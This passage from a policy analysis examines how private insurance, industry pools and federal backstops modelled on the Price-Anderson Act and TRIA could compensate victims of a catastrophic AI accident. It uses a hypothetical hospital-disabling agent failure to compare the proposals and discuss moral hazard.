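Real insurers can do somewhat better than this. A reinsurer can use the same capital to back its coverage of AI failures, Florida hurricanes and Japanese earthquakes, because these disasters are unlikely to happen in the same year. Insurers can also limit how many users of any one model they cover, but only if they know which model each customer uses, and the Lloyd's survey suggests they often don't. Different models may also fail together if they run on the same cloud service or if the same attack works on all of them.

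*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It identified dependence on a few foundation models, the general models that other companies build their products on, as the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. Aon, a large insurance broker, makes a similar point. The industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to *The coverage gap*, but not thousands of claims at once.

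One failure can also lead to claims on several kinds of policy. Romanosky and Robinson identify five mechanisms by which AI could cause losses to accumulate across lines of insurance. In the invented accident, a single insurer might cover a hospital's liability, a warehouse's spoiled stock and a delivery company's lost income. Its managers could think they had spread their risks across three businesses, even though one faulty agent caused all three losses in the same week.

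### The cyber insurance record

The first cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s, with narrow coverage and very low limits. Over the next two decades, insurers removed digital losses from their general policies, and specialists sold separate coverage for them. Between 2013 and 2017, large data breaches at companies such as Target and Equifax gave insurers claims to study, and cyber insurance became a mainstream product. CSIS estimates that this took roughly 20 years. If AI insurance took as long, it would mature in the mid-2040s.

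The AI insurance market could well develop faster than the cyber insurance market did, because insurers can copy the cyber market and AI claims are accumulating quickly. But AI also changes quickly, which makes past claims less useful. A model released next year may be able to do things that no insured model could do last year, whereas an insurer that studied house fires in 1990 could still use most of its findings in 2000.

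CSIS also distinguishes cyber from AI insurance on the grounds that a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software, whereas a faulty AI model can affect all its users. The first half of this claim is hard to accept after the CrowdStrike outage, which CSIS itself gives as an example of correlated losses. Cyber insurers also face correlated losses, and they have still built a large business.

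Cyber insurers have limited their exposure partly by refusing to cover the worst events. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required its insurers to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Cyber policies commonly exclude failures of the power grid or the wider internet, and most exclude bodily injury and damage to physical property. Policies that do apply often have low limits, as many did in the CrowdStrike outage.

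Merck's claim over NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack in 2017, shows that silent coverage can be valuable but slow to pay out. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies, and its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, more than six years after the attack. The dispute gave insurers a strong reason to write clearer exclusions.

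Supporters of private insurance also hope that it will make AI safer, because an insurer can charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its codes still shape how Americans build. Cyber insurance has a much poorer record. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University concluded in a 2025 study, which CSIS summarises, that it had largely failed to improve its customers' security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, asked shallow questions about security and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransoms, which arguably helped finance the criminals.

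CSIS replies that cyber insurers never had good ways to inspect their customers or pool data on attacks, and that governments could give AI insurers both. Schwarcz and Wolff agree about the data, and want regulators to require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form. But better data would not stop insurers from competing for customers by asking fewer questions. Schwarcz and Wolff's finding is mainly a reason not to rely on insurers to prevent accidents, since an insurer that does nothing for safety can still pay the victims.

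### Which losses private insurance can reach

Private insurance will probably grow to cover ordinary business claims. An injury from one robot, a defamatory chatbot answer or a biased hiring decision resembles claims that insurers already handle, and a $25 million or $50 million limit will usually be enough. These claims are also numerous and mostly independent of each other, so insurers can learn to price them. Some businesses may lose "silent" coverage, which comes from policies that don't mention AI, before they replace it, and small businesses may find the replacement expensive.

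A catastrophe is different, although some insurance would still pay. In the hypothetical accident, property insurers might pay for much of the $7 billion in damage under the owners' own policies. If the developer went bankrupt, the insurers' claims against it would compete with those of the 300 families, as happened in the PG&E case.

Hospitals and logistics companies that used the agent would also have liability insurance. If 500 of them had been careless and each had $10 million of applicable coverage, their insurers could owe up to $5 billion, half of the $10 billion for deaths and property. But the claimants would have to prove carelessness at each business separately, and an AI exclusion could remove the coverage.

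Private insurance could also cover some of the $50 billion in lost income that mostly can't be recovered through tort law. Some cyber policies pay a business when a technology supplier fails, whether or not the business could sue anyone. If insurers paid the same 10% to 20% share that Parametrix expected after the CrowdStrike outage, they would pay $5 billion to $10 billion. That estimate is probably too high for this accident, because Parametrix studied Fortune 500 companies, and a corner shop or a self-employed driver is less likely to have cyber insurance.

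Insurers have enough money to cover a very large AI accident. Worldwide, they paid more than $100 billion for natural disasters in 2024. *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a report, written by AIUC with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause around $100 billion in direct damage. AIUC sells AI insurance, and some people in the industry call such warnings overblown. Even if insurers can pay for such a loss, they may not be willing to cover it. They insure hurricanes because they have more than a century of records and know roughly where storms will strike. They have no such records for AI and don't know where losses would occur, and the most informative data would come from the kind of accident they are afraid to insure.

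Coverage for developers will probably grow, especially for those that let insurers test their models. According to CSIS, a large company can buy several billion dollars of coverage for well-understood risks such as property damage. If one developer could eventually get $3 billion of AI liability insurance, ten times OpenAI's reported coverage, it would still have to pay $7 billion itself for the deaths and property damage alone in the hypothetical accident. Victims or the public would bear whatever it could not pay.

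## The case for a layered federal backstop

If private insurers will cover only the first part of the losses from an AI catastrophe, victims need another source of money for the rest. Most proposals for a federal backstop start from the Price-Anderson Act. Congress passed it in 1957 because companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations when a single accident could bankrupt them. The Act divides the cost of an accident into layers, each of which pays only after the one below it runs out.

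### How the Price-Anderson Act works

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a reactor, and to keep the licence it must show that it can pay for harm to the public. The rules below apply to large reactors, which include every commercial reactor now operating in the United States.

Each nuclear power site must have $500 million of private liability insurance. One pool of insurers sells all of it, and a site with a single reactor pays about $1.1 million a year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If claims exceed $500 million, every company with a large reactor owes a retrospective premium, wherever the accident happens. Federal regulations in the eCFR cap this premium at $158,026,000 per reactor for each accident. If claims might exceed the total from insurance and premiums, each company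 can owe another 5%.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the resulting amounts.

| Source of money | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums on 95 reactors | $15.0 billion | $15.5 billion |
| 5% surcharge | $0.8 billion | $16.3 billion |

Companies pay retrospective premiums only after an accident, so the $15 billion is money they have promised but not yet paid. A company pays at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The statute, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, lets the commission pay victims sooner by asking Congress to advance the money or, if Congress has approved it, borrowing from the Treasury. The premiums then repay the advance with interest. If a company cannot pay its share,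 the commission can pay instead and recover the money from the company's reactor and revenue.

The industry gets a cap on its liability in return. It owes nothing beyond the $16.3 billion, however much harm the accident does.

The Act makes lawsuits easier for victims to win, at least after a severe release of radiation, known in the Act as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The reactor's owner cannot argue that it was careful or that the victim was partly at fault. It also cannot argue that she sued too late if she sued within three years of learning of her injury and its cause. Liability is therefore strict in practice, though the victim must still prove that the accident harmed her.

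All the suits go to one federal court. If claims may exceed the cap, nobody can pay out more than 15% of the cap, about $2.4 billion, without the court's approval. The court must approve a plan that sets which claims are paid first and reserves money for illnesses that appear years later. These rules keep the first plaintiffs who win from using up the money.

### Three Mile Island

The largest test of the system so far came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Private insurers had $140 million available. They gave evacuated families money for living expenses, replaced lost wages for more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over residents' economic losses. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs by the time the last suit ended in 2003.

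That is about half of what the insurers had available, and no American nuclear accident has ever cost more than the private insurance covered. Three Mile Island is therefore good evidence that insurers can pay quickly when everyone knows which company is responsible and the damage is moderate. It doesn't show whether the owners of 95 reactors would pay $15 billion for another company's disaster, because no accident has required them to contribute.

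### What happens above the cap

For large reactors, the Price-Anderson Act has no third layer in which the federal government pays whatever the industry cannot, though papers about AI often say it does.

The statute requires the commission to indemnify a reactor's owner (promise to pay its liabilities) only if the owner must carry less than $560 million of insurance and similar protection. Owners of large reactors must carry about $16 billion, so they don't qualify. The confusion is understandable, because even the Congressional Research Service writes at one point that the commission protects these companies against damages above the limit. It then explains that any such payment would need Congress's approval and that the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

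Congress promised in the Act to take "whatever action is determined to be necessary" to compensate the public in full. After a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the president has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the excess, possible sources of money and at least one compensation plan. Special rules limit the Senate's debate on a plan to ten hours. Congress could also tax reactor owners to fund the compensation. But no Congress can oblige a later one to vote for the money, so a victim whose claim falls above the cap has no legal right to be paid.

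The damage could exceed the liability cap by a large amount. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, in which three reactors released radiation, has caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, because each of the three reactors would count as a separate incident for the retrospective premiums.

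The federal government once indemnified large reactors directly. A 1975 White House memo in the Ford Library shows $435 million of federal indemnity on top of $125 million of private insurance. Congress then introduced retrospective premiums, which replaced the federal money as the industry grew and had replaced it entirely by 1982. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a draft report to Congress, discusses a "reinstatement" of the indemnity for large reactors, which implies that it no longer exists.

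Federal money still covers other nuclear risks. A reactor under 100 megawatts needs at most $74 million of private insurance, and the government pays further claims until the total reaches $560 million. The government also covers up to $16.6 billion per accident at Department of Energy sites run by contractors.

Commercial rocket launches are a closer precedent for a federal layer above private insurance. Under a system Congress created in 1988, officials estimate the largest loss a launch could plausibly cause, and the company must insure against it, up to $500 million for harm to the public. A launch over empty ocean therefore needs less insurance than one near a town. The government covers claims above the insurance, up to $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, and the company is liable for anything beyond that, with no cap. But Congress has to appropriate the federal money after an accident, so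 victims would depend on a vote here too.

### Trout's strict, exclusive and insured liability

In the short paper *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024), then an independent researcher, adapts the nuclear rules to the developers of the most advanced models. His rules would apply to a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The developer would be liable even if it had been careful, and victims could sue nobody else. The law would cap the developer's liability and require it to buy insurance.

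Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what developers can pay, so a liability cap is less of a concession to them than it seems. Suppose a developer has $20 billion and causes $60 billion of valid claims. Its victims could collect at most $20 billion under unlimited liability, but $50 billion if the law capped liability at that amount and required the developer to insure all of it. Trout thinks raising the cap far above roughly $200 billion would make developers do less without making them any more careful.

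This works only if somebody sells the insurance. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of it. Trout expects insurers to pool their money, as nuclear insurers do, but the nuclear pool still offers only $500 million per site after almost 70 years. He would have a government scheme cover the losses that private insurers can't, and developers would pay it fees based on their risk.

In the hypothetical accident, the 300 families would no longer have to prove that the developer had been careless, which would remove the most expensive part of their case. But they would lose the right to sue a hospital that had no backup. That would matter mainly if the developer's insurance did not cover every claim, because the families could not then seek the remainder from the hospital's insurance.

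### The 2026 industry report

Trout now works at the AI insurer AIUC and is the corresponding author of its July 2026 report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). AIUC could gain from laws that require developers to buy insurance or that limit insurers' losses. Other co-authors work for the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon. The co-authors do not necessarily endorse the whole report, and they also include Weil, who supports much larger punitive damages, a position unlikely to appeal to insurers.

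The report classifies accidents above roughly $50 billion as nearly impossible for ordinary private insurers to cover, so the invented accident would qualify. It suggests several sources of money:

- Ordinary insurers would pay first.
- The leading developers would insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Nuclear companies already have one for damage to their own sites.
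- Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose some or all of their value if a specified disaster happens. They would probably add little, since they provide only about 0.5% of coverage in the cyber market.
- The government would pay what remained.

In exchange, the government could demand better security, more disclosure and a share of the premiums. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of dangerous capabilities, which no private assessor could produce. These scores would give insurers some of the information they lack about the models.

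The report presents all this as a preliminary sketch. It describes the nuclear system as having a third, government-funded layer, so the backstop it proposes would give AI developers more federal support than owners of large reactors have.

### CSIS's staged backstop and Henson's broader one

CSIS makes the same mistake about Price-Anderson and proposes a similar design. Private companies would pay roughly the first $500 million of a loss, an industry pool would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would pay anything above that. CSIS credits these amounts to the industry report. But in its discussion of backstops, the report gives $500 million and about $13 billion as the nuclear layers, and it labels the proportions in its AI diagram as illustrative.

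CSIS's main addition is a timetable. It wants Congress to prepare the backstop now but authorise it only once a national incident database shows how often AI causes losses and regulators have established which of those losses insurers exclude. It argues that if the private market grows as Abraham and Sharkey expect, the backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing. That is true of the payments, but a guarantee can change how companies behave even if nobody ever claims on it.

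Trout and colleagues worry more about waiting. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers excluded terrorism from their policies. Airlines and builders then couldn't meet the insurance requirements in their loans, which grounded flights and stopped construction projects. Data on small AI incidents also wouldn't reveal much about the first catastrophe. Congress had almost no accidents to study when it passed Price-Anderson, three months before the country's first full-scale nuclear power station started up. It has changed the law's dollar amounts several times since. Congress could likewise set the structure for AI early and adjust the amounts as evidence accumulates.

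Henson's *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* extends the nuclear comparison furthest beyond catastrophes. Henson proposes a government-backed system, with its own pricing model and oversight, to cover the diverse and unpredictable harms of new AI technologies. Her examples include self-driving cars and risk management tools in health care. The case for federal support is weaker for these technologies, because crashes and medical errors are frequent enough for private insurers to learn to price them.

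| Proposal | Who pays | Losses covered | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trout | Developer's compulsory insurance up to a cap, then a government scheme | Critical AI Occurrences | Strict liability, with the developer as the only defendant |
| Trout and colleagues | Insurers, then developers' mutual and possibly bonds, then government | Catastrophes caused by frontier AI | Possible rules on security, disclosure and premium contributions |
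| CSIS | Private companies, then industry pool, then government | Large correlated losses from a failed foundation model | Better loss data first, and a definition of the event fixed in advance |
| Henson | Government-backed insurance | Harms from new AI technologies, including ordinary ones | A pricing model and public oversight |

Apparently no bill in Congress would enact any of these, and CSIS cites none in its recommendation. The AI LEAD Act would give victims new claims and the FRONTIER Act would require audits, but neither would provide federal money to pay victims.

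### The invented accident in layers

Suppose the accident's victims can claim on $0.5 billion of private insurance, then a $20 billion industry pool, then the federal government, which pays all remaining valid claims. The result depends almost entirely on whether the law counts lost income as a valid claim.

| Losses that count | Private insurance | Industry pool | Federal government | Left uncompensated |
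|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and property damage ($10 billion) | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | $0 | $50 billion |
| Plus a tenth of the lost income ($15 billion) | $0.5 billion | $14.5 billion | $0 | $45 billion |
| Plus half of the lost income ($35 billion) | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $14.5 billion | $25 billion |
| All losses ($60 billion) | $0.5 billion | $20 billion | $39.5 billion | $0 |

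If Congress created these layers but kept the economic loss rule, the government would pay nothing after a $60 billion disaster. The shops and drivers would be no better off than they are now, because a backstop pays only valid claims and most of them would have no valid claim. If Congress instead made every loss compensable, taxpayers would bear about two-thirds of the cost. Whether to cover lost income therefore matters more than the size of either private layer, yet the AI proposals cover it in much less detail.

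Copying the current rules for large reactors would produce a worse result. With a cap of $20.5 billion and no guaranteed federal layer, victims with $60 billion of valid claims would be sure of only 34 cents on the dollar, about what they could collect today from a developer with $20 billion. A developer as rich as Anthropic was in June 2026 could pay the whole $60 billion, but the cap would save it $39.5 billion, and victims would need Congress to make up the difference.

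The pool would help most if a small start-up caused the accident, because the pool would pay in full for deaths and property damage when the start-up could cover only a small fraction. Larger developers might reasonably object to paying for a start-up they have never dealt with. The nuclear industry's answer is that one company's accident damages public trust in all of them, and the same would probably be true of AI.

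### Building an industry pool for AI

The nuclear pool divides its cost among 95 broadly similar reactors, but only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models. If five of them shared a $20 billion pool equally, each could owe $4 billion, about 25 times the maximum premium for one reactor. At its 2025 rate of profit, Alphabet makes that much in less than two weeks, but a smaller developer might go bankrupt, which would leave the pool short of money to pay victims.

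Splitting the cost by revenue would be easier on small developers, but a careful company with many customers would pay more than a reckless one with few. Splitting it by risk would be fairer, but would require tests that everyone trusted.

A severe accident could also reduce the income of every company in the pool. If an AI agent disabled the country's hospitals, customers might stop using other developers' agents as well, whereas households near other reactors would still need electricity after a reactor accident. Paying in instalments would help the companies, but if the AI pool used the same annual limit as the nuclear one, it would collect only about $3.1 billion a year of its $20 billion. Even if only the $10 billion for deaths and property counted, the pool would need just over three years to raise its $9.5 billion share, so the families would have to wait or the Treasury would have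 to lend the money.

The nuclear system also depends on licences. A company that refuses to join the pool can't run a reactor, and one that fails to pay can lose its licence. AI developers need no federal licence to train or release a model, so Congress would have to find another way to make them join and pay. It would have particular trouble with foreign companies that publish their models' weights. If criminals used one of those models to attack a hospital, Congress would have to decide whether American developers should pay for harm done with a competitor's product.

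### Defining the event

A backstop needs a rule for which accidents it covers. CSIS would have Congress specify in advance the kind of model failure, the minimum total loss, and the official who certifies that an event qualifies. For terrorism insurance, that official is the Treasury secretary. Trout suggests similar criteria for his Critical AI Occurrences, and adds the type of threat (such as biological weapons) and what the accident harmed (such as critical infrastructure).

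CSIS cites *Merck v. ACE American Insurance* as a warning. The case was Merck's long dispute with its property insurers over the NotPetya cyberattack. Merck's policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. Western governments had blamed the attack on the Russian military, which was targeting Ukraine, but the malware had reached Merck through ordinary accounting software. The New Jersey appeals court held that the exclusion did not apply to such an attack on a civilian company. The parties settled the day before the state's highest court was due to hear the case, so that court never ruled.

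The vague wording helped Merck because American courts interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer that wrote them. Unclear wording in a federal backstop would be riskier for victims. They would have to show that their accident fitted the definition, and courts tend to give a narrow reading to any law that lets people collect money from the government.

The invented accident could lead to many disputes. The developer might say that its model worked properly and that the hospitals had given it too much access, in which case there may have been no "model failure". If a hacker had told the agent to attack, officials would have to decide whether a model that follows a criminal's instructions has failed. Which losses count toward the minimum could be just as contentious. With a threshold of $20 billion, the accident would qualify if the law counted all $60 billion, but not if it counted only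 deaths and property damage.

Nuclear law avoids much of the dispute over what counts as a nuclear accident because instruments can detect radiation. AI damage has no equivalent marker. If a faulty update like CrowdStrike's crashed millions of computers and an AI model had written part of the update, people could argue for years about whether the crash was an AI accident.

Congress could reduce disputes by separating the rule for releasing money from the rule for liability, as Price-Anderson does. The nuclear industry's retrospective premiums become due when claims exceed the private insurance, even if nobody has certified that the accident was extraordinary. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to make that finding only before companies lose their defences. It decided in 1980 that Three Mile Island was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, but the insurers still paid. An AI law could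 open each layer when valid claims reached a set amount. Officials would then face the harder question of what type of accident had occurred only when deciding whether victims had to prove carelessness. They would still need a basic definition of an AI accident, but less money would depend on how they classified its cause.

### Choosing the size of each layer

The $0.5 billion and $20 billion in the example come from nuclear power and rough guesses, so they are weak evidence of what AI insurers and developers could pay. Trout and colleagues recommend that regulators commission detailed AI catastrophe scenarios. They name the British insurance regulator, the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office and Lloyd's of London as possible organisers.

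In such an exercise, a regulator gives every insurer the same hypothetical accident. Each insurer works out what it would owe under its policies and subtracts what its reinsurers would pay, and the regulator adds up the results. Lloyd's already does this for hurricanes and other disasters. A similar exercise for an AI accident might reveal which insurers had covered the same AI agent's failure several times over.

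The answers could change the taxpayers' share considerably. If insurers could cover $3 billion instead of $0.5 billion, the government would pay $37 billion of the $60 billion instead of $39.5 billion. Doubling the industry pool to $40 billion would cut the government's share to $19.5 billion, even if private insurance stayed at $0.5 billion. To choose the pool's size, Congress would need to know how much each developer could pay without failing. Arceneaux and colleagues studied this question for nuclear companies by comparing possible retrospective premiums with the companies' cash flow. Anthropic's public accounts now make a similar calculation possible for at least one AI developer.

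Scenarios can't be used to estimate how likely an accident is, which Congress would need to know to charge developers a fair price for the federal layer. They also tend to leave out losses that never become insurance claims. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the 11 September attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which deaths and property damage account for $56 billion. They attribute most of the total to a "fear factor" that changed consumer behavior. Fear might also keep people away from hospitals, banks or airlines after an AI disaster, and none of the proposed backstops clearly covers the income those businesses would lose.

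## Whether a federal backstop would weaken care

A backstop could create moral hazard, making companies less careful long before it paid anyone. Critics of federal insurance point to earlier programmes, and *Insuring Against Terror?* (Manns 2003) called flood insurance and similar schemes "rife with moral hazards". Federal flood insurance charged many owners less than their expected losses, and some owners rebuilt in the same place after every flood. Congress cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt in 2017.

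### The case against public money

AI developers decide when to release a model, and their shareholders keep the profits. If taxpayers pay for the worst accidents, a hasty release puts less of the shareholders' money at risk and more of everyone else's. Hospitals that expect the government to compensate their patients also have less reason to keep a backup system.

Free federal coverage would also undercut private insurers, so a private market for large AI losses might never develop. Congress could then cite the lack of one as a reason to keep the programme.

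A backstop may also come with a cap on the developer's liability, as Trout proposes, and a cap favours the richest companies. Suppose three uninsured developers each have a 1% chance of causing $60 billion in valid claims, and the law caps liability at $20.5 billion.

| Developer's assets | Expected liability without the cap | Expected liability with the cap | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
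| $20 billion | $200 million | $200 million | $0 |
| $130 billion | $600 million | $205 million | $395 million |

With the cap, the richest developer would pay at most $205 million for a precaution that removed the risk entirely, down from $600 million. The two smaller developers gain nothing from the cap, because they could never have paid more than the capped amount.

But the table also shows that the cap is what reduces care, and Congress could create a backstop without one. If every developer remained liable for everything it owned and federal money covered only the shortfall, the backstop would weaken developers' incentives very little, since they already ignore losses they could never pay. It could still make hospitals, lenders and insurers less careful.

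### How the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act works

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) is a useful test of these arguments because it gives insurers federal reinsurance without charging them in advance. Before September 2001, insurers covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra cost. Their losses from the attacks exceeded $45 billion in inflation-adjusted dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting America*, and they then reduced their terrorism coverage. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had been paying $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism coverage. After the attacks, insurers offered it $150 million of coverage for $6.9 million a year.

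Congress passed TRIA in November 2002 as a three-year measure. It requires insurers to offer terrorism coverage to their commercial customers, who can refuse it, and shares the cost of an attack as follows:

- Certification: the Treasury secretary must certify the attack as an act of terrorism, which requires more than $5 million of insured losses.
- Trigger: the government pays only if the industry's insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year.
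- Deductible: each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums from the types of insurance in the programme.
- Federal share: the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible.
- Cap: neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles owe anything for losses above $100 billion in a year.
- Recovery: the Treasury can recover its payments through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies across the country. It must do so, at 140% of what it paid, if insurers' own share of the losses is below a set industry total, which was about $41 billion in 2020.

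Suppose an insurer with $5 billion of relevant premiums faces $6 billion of claims after a terrorist attack. It pays its $1 billion deductible and a fifth of the other $5 billion, for a total of $2 billion, and the government pays the remaining $4 billion. If this is the year's only attack, the Treasury must then collect $5.6 billion through a surcharge on policyholders, including businesses that never bought terrorism coverage. The surcharge protects taxpayers, but it doesn't encourage care, because a business pays the same rate however well it protected its buildings.

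The government has never paid a claim under TRIA. No attack has been certified since the programme began, according to FDD's *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026), a comment to the Treasury from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. An insurance lobbyist told Insurance Journal that the programme had supported billions of dollars of development "at virtually no cost to taxpayers". That is true of the payments so far, but taxpayers have carried a large risk for more than 20 years without collecting a premium.

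### What insurers did with free reinsurance

In a 2026 industry report, Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a "straight subsidy" and say there is evidence that it has created moral hazard. They cite *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance* (Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2011), which found that American insurers spread their risks much less widely in terrorism insurance, where they have federal support, than in property insurance, where they don't. The study calls this "tentative evidence" of moral hazard.

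A companion paper by Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther (2010), *Corporate Demand for Insurance*, shows how such a comparison works, using 2007 records from the broker Marsh. A customer that makes up a large share of an insurer's business concentrates the insurer's risk, so a cautious insurer should charge that customer more. Insurers did so for property insurance, but the customer's share had no significant effect on the price of terrorism insurance.

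Free reinsurance is one explanation. Another, also given in the paper, is that TRIA requires insurers to offer terrorism coverage to all their commercial customers, which makes it harder for them to diversify their risks. The pricing analysis covered only 421 customers and 15 insurers in one year, too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

The evidence also covers only insurers, so it doesn't show that the businesses they insure, such as owners of office towers, hired fewer guards because of TRIA. For AI, the closest equivalent would be an insurer that stopped tracking how many of its customers depended on the same model because the government would pay most of the claims if that model failed. That would be a serious problem, but it would not show that developers had become careless.

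The evidence on crowding out is mixed. The share of large companies with terrorism coverage rose from 23% in mid-2003 to 59% in 2007, so TRIA seems to have helped the insurance market recover. Private reinsurers are more likely to have lost business, because they have to charge for what the government provides free.

Congress could also charge for the backstop, as Britain and France do for their terrorism schemes. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues estimated that a 10% price rise would reduce the amount of terrorism coverage businesses bought by only about 2.4%, and a later version, Michel-Kerjan, Raschky and Kunreuther (2013), also found that demand responded only weakly to price. This suggests that the government could have charged something without destroying the market, despite the usual objection that businesses would drop their coverage if it cost more. The estimate may not hold for a much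 larger increase.

### Why TRIA would rarely cover AI losses

A backstop for terrorism would do little for victims of an AI accident, because it covers only acts intended to coerce the public or influence the government. The act must also be violent or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure, and the damage must generally occur in the United States.

The agent in the invented accident disabled hospitals without trying to coerce anyone, so the 300 deaths it caused would not count as terrorism. A criminal who used AI to shut down a hospital for ransom would probably not count as a terrorist either, because he wanted money. An extremist who did it to force a change in government policy might. Even if an attack counted as terrorism, TRIA would cover only losses that insurers already owe under certain kinds of insurance. It excludes professional liability insurance, which software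 companies often use to cover claims that their product failed.

Ordinary cyberattacks face similar obstacles. Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* summarises a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The office concluded that many attacks might not be violent enough, might lack a clear political purpose, or might cause damage that is hard to locate. It suggested that any federal response to cyberterrorism might need a separate programme, with security requirements or incentives to limit moral hazard.

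FDD wants a separate programme for cyber losses in general. Federal payments would begin when the industry's total losses passed a threshold, so no official would have to identify the attacker's motive. Insurers would pay a first share of their losses and a fraction of the rest, and would have to share anonymised data about attacks. This design would suit AI accidents better than TRIA does, but it would still cover only insured losses.

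### The bills to renew it

The federal terrorism insurance programme, created in 2002 to last three years, is now due to expire on 31 December 2027. The Senate passed a seven-year extension by unanimous consent on 28 September 2026 (Hemenway 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The House had also passed a seven-year extension, but the two versions differed on key thresholds (Rosanes 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). Like the AI bills, the extension will lapse unless the two chambers agree on one text before this Congress ends.

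Hermann reports that the House bill, H.R. 7128, would give the Treasury 30 days after an attack to announce that it was considering certification, and another 90 to decide. The minimum loss for certification would rise from $5 million to $10 million in 2029.

The House Financial Services Committee voted 49 to 2 against an amendment that would have cut the federal share to 70%, raised the trigger to $250 million and required a study of charging insurers an annual fee. The vote supports the opponents' prediction that a temporary subsidy becomes permanent because the businesses that benefit lobby to keep it and few voters notice its cost. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) recommends a sunset clause for an AI programme, but the clause offers limited protection if Congress keeps renewing the programme.

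### What limited liability is worth to nuclear operators

Reactor owners receive a different kind of subsidy, because the Price-Anderson Act caps what they owe after an accident. Economists value this subsidy by estimating the losses above the cap that an owner would expect to pay if its liability were unlimited.

In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell made the best-known estimate of the cap's value, about $22 million a year for each reactor under the rules Congress adopted in 1988. They inferred from the price of private nuclear insurance how likely insurers thought accidents of different sizes were, then extended the results to an assumed worst case. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected what they considered a mistake in that calculation and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the value at about $600,000, or less than 1% of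 the cost of power from a new reactor.

The highest estimate is more than 35 times the lowest, before adjusting for inflation. For today's 95 reactors, the annual subsidy would be about $2.1 billion at the highest estimate and $57 million at the lowest.

Such estimates differ so much because they depend on the probability of accidents that almost never happen. If an accident would cost $100 billion more than the cap, the cap is worth $10 million a year if the annual probability is one in 10,000, but $100,000 if it is one in a million. Insurance prices are of little use for estimating the largest losses, because insurers cover only the first $500 million.

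Comparing the cap with unlimited liability also overstates how much the cap benefits an owner that would go bankrupt long before paying the extra $100 billion.

None of these figures shows whether the cap made reactors less safe. Reactor owners have reasons besides liability to be careful, because federal inspectors can shut down a dangerous reactor and an accident can wipe out an owner's whole investment. AI developers also risk losing their business, but they face much weaker oversight before release.

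### The promise the government has already made

Supporters of a backstop reply that moral hazard exists even without one. Trout and colleagues argue that no government can credibly promise to refuse help after a disaster, so companies and households may already expect help and prepare less. Economists call this "charity hazard". Within two weeks of the September 2001 attacks, Congress gave airlines $5 billion in cash and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. It also rescued banks in 2008.

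Four in ten of the large companies in the 2007 Marsh data declined terrorism coverage. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues suggest that some may have expected a federal rescue, though they could not test this with their data.

Informal government aid also costs money. RAND compared keeping TRIA with letting it expire, and counted the aid the government might give to people with uninsured losses. With that aid included, RAND found that taxpayers were better off with TRIA, because it led private insurers to cover more of the damage from smaller attacks (*RAND Study Finds Taxpayers, Policyholders Benefit from Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, Claims Journal, 2007). The American Action Forum, a think tank, accepts that the free backstop subsidises insurance prices, but says that without TRIA, payments to uninsured victims would depend on political bargaining and extensive litigation.

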